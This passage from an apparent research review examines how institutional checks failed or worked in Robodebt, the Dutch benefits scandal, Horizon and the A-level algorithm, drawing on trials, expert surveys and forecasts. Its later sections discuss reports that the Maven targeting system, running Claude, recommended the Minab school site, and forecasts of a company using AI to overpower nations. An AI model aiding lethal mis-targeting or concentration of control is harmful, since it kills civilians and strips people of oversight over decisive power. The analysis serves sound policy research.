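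The number of victims is uncertain. Dutch News reported that social workers had removed over 1,600 children from affected families, but in the same month its *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) gave the figure as 3,104. Neither figure separates out the children who would have gone into care anyway. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. Each received €30,000 or more, so the error would have cost at least €600 million. The claim rests on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, and it doesn't cast doubt on the harm to the other parents.

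In 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. The national ombudsman published a critical report that year, but the authority did not change course until journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the story. Parliament's first inquiry, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), led to the government's resignation in January 2021.

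Parents could also go to court, and many did. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment even after a minor error. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the judiciary had offered people no protection and that cabinet and parliament had failed them too, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

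The judges heard about the harm, had the power to stop it and decided that the law allowed it, so for an individual family the harm was not strictly unchecked. But each judge saw one parent with incomplete paperwork, and it took much longer for anyone with power to examine what the policy was doing to all the families together.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, were contractually responsible for losses, and many covered the shortfalls with their own money. The Post Office could also prosecute them itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

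The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) covers the human cost and compensation. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that at least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves because of the scandal and at least 59 more considered suicide. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew the software could make mistakes.

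The courts might have discovered this far earlier. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, and the courts went back to presuming that a machine worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records that showed Horizon was faulty. A defendant who did not know what those records contained had great difficulty asking for the right ones.

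An example with invented numbers shows how much this presumption can matter. Suppose that in one year sub-postmasters steal from 20 of 10,000 branches and software errors create false shortfalls in another 40. A shortfall is then twice as likely to be a software error as a theft, even though the software is right in 99.6 per cent of branches, because theft is even rarer than software error. A court that presumes the software was working would overlook the 40 errors and treat all 60 shortfalls as thefts.

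The repeal is better evidence for the 2020 argument than most of what happened in Australia. Parliament removed a safeguard for reasons unrelated to Horizon and before most of the prosecutions, so we can see the gap directly instead of inferring it from the harm. But the old safeguard was fairly weak, because a witness with no technical training could vouch for a computer. The Post Office would probably have found such a witness.

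*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its expert witness had not disclosed known bugs, and prosecutions largely stopped over the next two years. The Post Office kept defending the old convictions until 555 sub-postmasters won a High Court case in 2019. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, admits that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

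### A harm that ended in four days

England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated what grade each pupil would have got, and an algorithm adjusted the estimates, mainly to match the school's past results. When pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, about 39 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had estimated. Pupils protested, newspapers and television covered the story heavily, and lawyers prepared challenges. On 17 August the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' estimates.

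The exams regulator, Ofqual, deserves little credit, because it had designed the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help months earlier, but the two could not agree on confidentiality terms. The quick reversal did not undo all the damage, since some universities had already filled their places. The teachers' estimates were certainly more generous than the algorithm's grades, but it is not obvious that they were more accurate.

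| System | What it claimed | What people could compare it with | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An overpaid benefit | Payslips up to five years old | About 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Fraud | Nothing, as parents got no reasons | About 15 years |
| Horizon | Missing cash | Error records they did not have | About 15 years of prosecutions |
| A-level algorithm | A lower grade | The grade their teachers had predicted | 4 days |

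Robodebt was also widely covered in the press within months of its national launch, yet it continued for almost three more years, so press coverage does not explain the difference. The pupils had the advantage of all receiving their results on the same morning, which made the pattern obvious within hours, while benefit claimants received their letters over several years. The pupils' parents also came from every social class, and many voted for the governing party. Conceding to the pupils cost the Treasury little, whereas the Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

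In the three slow cases, people were also accused of taking money that was not theirs. Anyone who protested could sound like a cheat making excuses, whereas nobody thought a pupil with a disappointing grade was a criminal. Australian ministers answered critics by talking about fraud. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule and blamed politicians for giving a different impression.

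Comparing four cases can't separate these explanations, because the pupils had all the advantages at once. But most of the explanations concern who the victims were and how much power they already had. This supports the view that power shapes institutions at least as much as the reverse.

### Minab

The most serious recent allegation about advanced AI concerns a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts differ slightly. Most of the dead were children.

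The cause is still disputed. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review who blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, had recommended targeting the school site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any.

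*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) shows how quickly such allegations come to be stated as fact. The partisan newsletter's headline presents AI as the Pentagon's explanation, but its text describes anonymous officials who named several causes. The Pentagon has published no explanation. It began an investigation in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

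David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. Even if Petraeus is right, whether the person who approved this target could realistically have rejected it depends on how many people were reviewing targets and what they could see.

AI may have made little difference. In 1999, without any modern AI, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because of outdated maps. If the list of buildings at Minab was wrong, an analyst working by hand might have chosen the same target, though the analyst would perhaps have had more time to notice a playground.

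Erfan writes that cuts had gutted the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. If so, a safeguard was weakened before the harm, as happened with Horizon, and Minab would fit the 2020 argument unusually well. So far, the report of the cuts depends on anonymous officials cited by Bloomberg. Minab also differs from Robodebt, whose critics had years to stop further letters. A check on an air strike has to work before the missile hits, because courts and newspapers cannot interrupt the strike.

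### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The other dispute is about who may limit the military's use of AI. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

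Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The judge treated it as retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for regarding Claude as a security risk. The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not directly contradict each other. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

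The department's supporters and Anthropic's supporters can both argue against concentrated power, but they disagree about whose power is the greater danger. The department's supporters can argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that can change how its model behaves. In their view, Anthropic held the chokepoint. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company may decline to sell something, and that if a government can punish it for declining, others will be less likely to refuse.

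None of these reports describes anyone using Claude for a purpose Anthropic wanted to rule out, so the case is evidence about power more than about harm. Courts were available and reasonably fast, with the first two rulings taking less than seven months. Anthropic could also afford to fight in both courts at once, which few recipients of Robodebt letters could have done. The dispute shows how much depends on the law itself. If a contract permits every lawful use, anything Congress has not prohibited is allowed unless the supplier or the system's operators refuse.

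### How far the cases can be trusted

The Australian inquiry obtained over 958,000 documents and found that officials had misled an ombudsman, which no survey or index could have revealed. But inquiries follow harms, so they can badly mislead readers about how often checks fail. Suppose 100 agencies introduce faulty systems, and checks stop 90 of them within a month. The other ten continue for years, and three of those lead to a public inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that checks always fail, even though they stopped 90 per cent of the faulty systems. That reader would also miss the seven systems that continued without an inquiry, which may be worse than the three that became known.

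The cases also count against a simple version of the gap argument, since Australia had an ombudsman and a tribunal, the Netherlands had courts that heard parents' appeals, and Britain had criminal trials with juries. Calling all of these too weak just because the harm continued would make the argument true by definition. In each country, people won or lost one case at a time, while the organisation that ran the system held the information that would have shown a pattern. A narrower, more promising version of the argument is that each country lacked someone who could obtain that information without relying on the organisation's goodwill and apply what they learned to everyone affected. Before any harm occurs, one can check whether a country has such a person. But this explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

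Advanced AI may make patterns of error harder to find. A lawyer could see what was wrong with Robodebt from a short description of income averaging, and Amato could see it from her own bill. There may be no such short description of how a model trained on millions of past claims reaches its results, and its errors may differ from person to person. Officials could still withhold legal advice or settle every losing case just as effectively, whatever the software does.

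AI could also have made Robodebt unnecessary. The department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies with as few staff as possible, and averaging saved it from asking each employer for fortnightly figures. An AI agent could now send those requests and read the replies cheaply. These checks would have found far fewer debts, and the savings ministers had promised would have disappeared.

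## Trials and natural experiments: what changes when a check is added or removed

The inquiries into Robodebt and Horizon could not show what would have happened with a stronger ombudsman or a better rule of evidence. Randomised trials and natural experiments can answer such questions. A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide where a check applies. A natural experiment relies on an outside event that adds or removes a check, such as a law taking effect or a newspaper closing.

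Trials and natural experiments provide the best evidence of causation. Trials are the stronger of the two because they assign checks by lottery, which even firms with influence over the rules can't affect. But nearly all the good studies come from other industries, so applying their results to AI requires some extrapolation.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same plant, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could still switch to a more lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper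 one cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the board. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

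- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

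The researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found. Auditors who were only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean plants look dirtier, so many were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

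Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. However, auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of plants as just under the particulate limit, when the true figure was 14 per cent.

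About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

On the standard test for organic waste in water, plants that discharged their water without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring the average down to about 130, still more than four times the limit. It is therefore not surprising that the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance.

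Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was much more likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 per cent of the time when its inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, but over 70 per cent of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The lottery did not test this explanation directly, because the board punished both groups in the same way.

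The estimate also depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 0.5 per cent of all readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Auditors reported much more pollution once they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately. The changes didn't raise participation. In both groups, roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year. Non-participation is an even worse problem under New York's law on hiring tools.

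The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Duflo and colleagues report in a later summary that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. However, the trial lasted only two years, and a permanent system would give plants longer to find ways around it, such as bribing the colleges that repeat the readings.

### When a local newspaper closes

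While the Gujarat trial added a check, *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied the removal of one, the closure of a local newspaper. The researchers looked at what happened after a closure at about 10,600 sites, including factories, shops and mines, owned by publicly traded companies. They collected 26,450 violations at these sites, between 2000 and 2017, of US federal rules on matters such as pollution, workplace safety and discrimination.

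The method compares the change in violations in places that lost a newspaper with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose violations rise from 100 to 108 in places that lose a newspaper, and from 100 to 106 elsewhere. The closure is then estimated to have caused 2 extra violations rather than 8, because the other 6 would presumably have happened anyway. The comparison group included other sites owned by the same companies, which helps to rule out a change of policy at head office as the cause.

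In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. If both figures are right, the average violation became considerably more serious, or at least drew a larger penalty.

Newspapers tend to close in towns that are already in trouble, where struggling companies may break more rules whether or not the paper closes. Heese and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the closures themselves contributed to the violations. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and at sites belonging to large or well-known companies, which reporters write about most. A local recession would have affected less prominent companies too. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made closures more likely without giving a factory any reason to break safety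 rules, and violations also rose after these closures.

The data include only violations that an agency detected and punished. If reporters used to alert the agencies, closures would leave more violations out of the data, and the true effect would be larger than 1.1 per cent. Toxic releases also increased after closures, and they don't depend on anyone bringing a case because they are not necessarily illegal.

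The result is more impressive because there were good reasons to expect no effect. Local papers earn about 60 per cent of their revenue from advertising, much of it from the companies they would have to investigate, and earlier research had found that they write too kindly about local firms. The result supports the claim that social infrastructure restrains companies, but the effect is small, at 1.1 per cent, and most of the restraint evidently came from elsewhere.

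### Telling the public and telling a regulator

Many proposals for AI would require companies to disclose failures. American states have tried this with data breaches. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state required organisations to notify people whose personal information they had lost. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that already had a law with those that did not yet have one.

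*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison for 2002 to 2009, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version put the figure at 5.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent.

The laws may have had a larger effect on thefts caused by breaches than the 6.1 per cent figure suggests. The earlier version counts every reported identity theft, including those that began with a stolen wallet, and the published abstract attributes at most 35 per cent of known identity theft to company breaches. If total identity theft fell by 6.1 per cent, and all of the fall came from breaches, the laws prevented at least a sixth of the thefts that breaches would have caused. That would be a large effect, given how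 few people acted on the letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send letters, but the study had no way to measure this.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used twenty years of data to examine the laws' provisions separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states whose identity theft had followed a similar path before adoption.

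| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Company must also tell a state regulator | about −10% |
| Law covers encrypted data | about −10% |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −3 to −5% |
| People affected can sue | −3 to −5% |
| Company must give notice even when it judges the risk low | about +5% |

Notifying a regulator of a breach had at least twice the effect of notifying the victims. A victim who receives a letter can watch their own bank account, but a regulator can see that a company has had three breaches in a year and investigate it. In the Australian and Dutch benefit scandals, too, each letter went to someone who could see only their own case.

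The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive many letters about trivial breaches may stop reading them, or the letters may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored. In the second case, the law would have improved reporting without increasing theft.

Kesari's results may also explain why Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. They counted a law as strict if it had a low threshold for notification, covered every kind of organisation and allowed people to sue. On Kesari's figures, a low threshold does harm and a right to sue does some good, so the two effects would largely cancel out in a law with both.

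According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), it is far from settled whether these laws work. Public disclosure alone probably has a small effect at best, and a duty to inform someone with powers of investigation seems more promising.

### A privacy law that helped Google

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits what organisations may do with personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these suppliers receive data about each visitor.

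For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. Within a week of the GDPR's enforcement deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the cut came within a couple of days of the deadline, so the law is almost certainly the reason.

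Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the whole market rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, and for advertising it rose by 25 per cent, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped just one of them, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

The index is this low partly because it counts ties rather than sales. Google's platform reached 78 per cent of the sites but accounted for only about 15 per cent of the advertising ties, since a site can have several advertising suppliers.

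Site owners may have preferred Google because its product was better or because a large supplier seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent, so visitors' choices do not seem to have caused the increase.

By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues trust their figures for the first week much more than the later ones, because the law applied so widely that they had no clean comparison group, and websites had already been adding suppliers for years. Weak enforcement may have contributed to the rebound. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities reported lacking the staff, money or technical means to do their work.

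*European privacy law and global markets for data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that most suppliers lost market share while Google gained significantly. Neither study measured whether people's privacy improved, though for a while fewer companies received each visitor's data.

A similar law for AI might lead hospitals and banks to drop small developers, even if it applied equally to all developers. The danger is probably greatest when the buyer is liable for the supplier's mistakes and can't easily judge the supplier's quality, because a well-known supplier is then the safest choice.

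### Publishing the error rates of AI companies

AI had an early test of this kind, when its products were narrower than today's. In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades reported how often commercial software misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. Errors were most common for women with darker skin. The audit named three companies: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misjudged 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos,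 a smaller company, misjudged 22.5 per cent.

Publicity probably made some difference, but the audits can't show how much, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before the first audit came out. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent then, it would have improved by almost 19 points without being named, about as much as the least improved of the named companies. The newspaper study could subtract the change at unaffected sites, but the change at Amazon and Kairos is unknown. Five companies is also a very small sample, and the three that had been named could have tuned their software to that kind of photograph.

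The companies in this audit made the repair without any regulator threatening a fine, whereas the Gujarat plants that faced little risk of punishment barely changed. The repair may have been cheap, since a software company can train a new version once and supply it to every customer, while a textile factory has to buy and run treatment equipment. The audit also gave each company a single embarrassing number that a competitor could beat. It did not change who could use the software or for what purpose.

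### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution in their paper that the result may not apply to other sectors, but in a later summary they consider it reasonable to assume that an adapted version of the remedy would produce similar results in other audit markets. Companies choose and pay their own auditors almost everywhere, so the same conflict of interest exists in other sectors. The remedy is harder to transfer to AI because it depended on conditions that AI often lacks.

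The most important was that someone else could repeat the measurement. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same answer, so a large difference points to carelessness or fraud. Some AI audits can be checked this way. A second auditor could rerun a test of error rates on a fixed set of cases, which would quickly have exposed the New York audit that used random numbers. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a welfare program treats single parents unfairly because they define unfairness differently, and tying their pay to agreement would teach them to guess what the checker thinks. Johnson and colleagues note a similar difficulty with privacy, where compliance, unlike vehicle emissions, can be subjective and hard to observe.

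Gujarat also had plenty of plants and auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, so random assignment was easy and one bad auditor could do only limited damage. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and few outsiders have the skill to examine those models. If there were only three qualified auditors, assigning them by lottery would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient one, but all three might hope to work for that developer later. Whoever appoints the auditors would also have considerable power over a very small industry.

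The board in Gujarat could cut off a factory's electricity, and in the year before the trial about a tenth of the study's plants that filed audits lost their utilities at least once. An AI regulator that adopted random assignment and central payment of auditors without a comparable penalty might get much more honest reports but little change in what companies do. The facial analysis audit suggests that publicity can sometimes replace a penalty, at least when the fault is easy to express as a number and cheap to fix.

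The evidence is thinnest on power. Only the studies of the European privacy law measured concentration, and they measured it among suppliers to websites, not in control over a society's important decisions. None of the research tested extreme power concentration, and no trial could, because nobody can randomly assign countries to be ruled by a tiny group. All of these checks also operated under governments and courts that companies had to obey. In Gujarat, for example, industry went to court before the trial to have the whole audit requirement thrown out, partly on the grounds that the board ignored the reports, but it lost and the plants still had to have audits.

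## Expert surveys and forecasts

Nobody has yet used AI to take control of a whole society, so the available estimates of how likely this is come from people's judgement, sometimes combined with a simple model. The largest collection of such judgements is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. This lets someone who misread a definition correct the mistake, and nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the experts received charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons behind them, and could revise their own ratings. The form already contained their earlier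 answers, so leaving them unchanged was the easiest option. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from a database and by referral, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 or so came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

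People who agree to fill in three long questionnaires about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Suppose the fifth of invitees who accepted gave a risk an average probability of 18 per cent, and the rest would have given it 5 per cent (an invented figure). The average for everyone invited would then be under 8 per cent.

### A close fourth out of 24

For each risk, experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Power centralisation had the fourth-highest average severity, at 3.47, and the panel gave it an 18 per cent probability of catastrophe. For example, an expert who gave the five levels 5, 11, 34, 32 and 18 points, respectively, would have matched both figures.

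The ranking means little, because the top three risks all scored 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44. The panel's average probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but their margins of error overlap heavily:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
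| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Specialists in concentrated power may have chosen their field because it frightened them, but the worry is evidently not confined to them. When the researchers asked the whole panel to name the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, more than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent.

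The 18 per cent is not the probability of extreme power concentration, because the category also covers inequality and harm could count as catastrophic on financial cost alone. Harm met the threshold if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A dominant supplier that overcharged its customers by $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years, even if every parliament and court still worked. An expert who expected such a monopoly could reasonably have given a high figure. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

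The experts also gave probabilities for a future in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Their estimate for power centralisation fell from 18 to 11 per cent, or by about two-fifths. Their estimate for the risk from competitive races between developers fell by about three-fifths, to 7 per cent. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Others pointed to economies of scale in compute and to the way commercial and political power reinforce each other, much as Zingales describes.

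On average, the panel believes that filling gaps would reduce the danger from concentrated power, but that much of the danger would remain. It is unknown which gaps the experts had in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so one expert may have imagined strict competition law and another a voluntary code. The researchers also didn't ask whether any particular measure would work.

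### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts agreed more about who would suffer. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly. By this standard, the experts agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated the companies that supply computing capacity and data as only minimally vulnerable to most of the 24 risks.

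The panel gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It gave much less to members of the public who are affected by AI, reasoning that they have little power to change anything. The people who would have to act are therefore mostly not the people who would be hurt, which the researchers call a moral hazard. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid made a similar argument about developers in 2020. The survey shows that many others now share their view, but it adds no new evidence that the view is correct.

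Panellists assigned comparatively little responsibility to infrastructure providers, which is odd if control of chips is a main source of power. This may be because the category combined suppliers of computing capacity with suppliers of data. Companies like Google also develop models, so panellists may have assigned their responsibility to model developers instead.

Experts can rate an institution as highly responsible for a risk without thinking it is ready to act. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of the ability to address a risk, the duty to address it, and a role in causing it. A government could therefore score highly because it ought to act, even if it has nobody who can examine a model. The panel's rating of governance failure, another of the 24 risks, is a better guide to readiness. Experts gave it about a 14 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030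 without new safeguards.

The researchers set no consensus standard for severity, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Power centralisation and AI misalignment were among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no comparable historical cases on which to base an estimate.

### Fewer than 25 people

The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) makes a more specific and much more extreme forecast in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November through the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

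This figure and the Delphi panel's 18 per cent measure very different things, although the numbers are close. The panel considered a five-year period and a threshold that a costly monopoly might reach. The Forethought estimate covers an outcome in which almost everyone permanently loses control, which would exclude rule by a party of five hundred members.

The 23 per cent combines the author's gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it can also magnify small errors. If a route to power requires four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole route has a chance of about 6 per cent. At 60 per cent a step it would be 13 per cent, and at 40 per cent under 3 per cent. Few people can tell whether their gut feeling is closer to 50 or 60 per cent, and the author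 says the ranges are wide.

Most of the risk in this forecast involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent.

The Delphi panel most wanted governments and developers to act, but these are also the two groups that would be conspiring if a leader and a company allied to concentrate power. A law that makes them work closely together on safety might reduce accidents but also make such an alliance easier. The difficulty with the other main route is that courts and newspapers in a democracy can do little to restrain the ruler of another country.

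### Whether a government could stop a company

Company leaders get a low share because, according to nonplus, the government of a company's home country would notice if the company grew too strong and could stop it. This is a claim about soft infrastructure. A government needs officials with access to the company's unreleased models and the skill to understand them if it is to see the danger. It also needs legal powers to stop the company, people willing to use them, and enough time.

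The American government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it has the means to act against an AI company. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk within a week after it refused new contract terms. But Anthropic had refused openly, so officials did not have to detect anything. A less encouraging example is the New York department that overlooked most of the possible violations in 32 companies' hiring audits, even though the audits were on public websites.

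*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) takes a sharply different view, starting from the small gaps between today's leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI begins to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a few months make an enormous difference. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI, because nothing else could defend against AI that strong.

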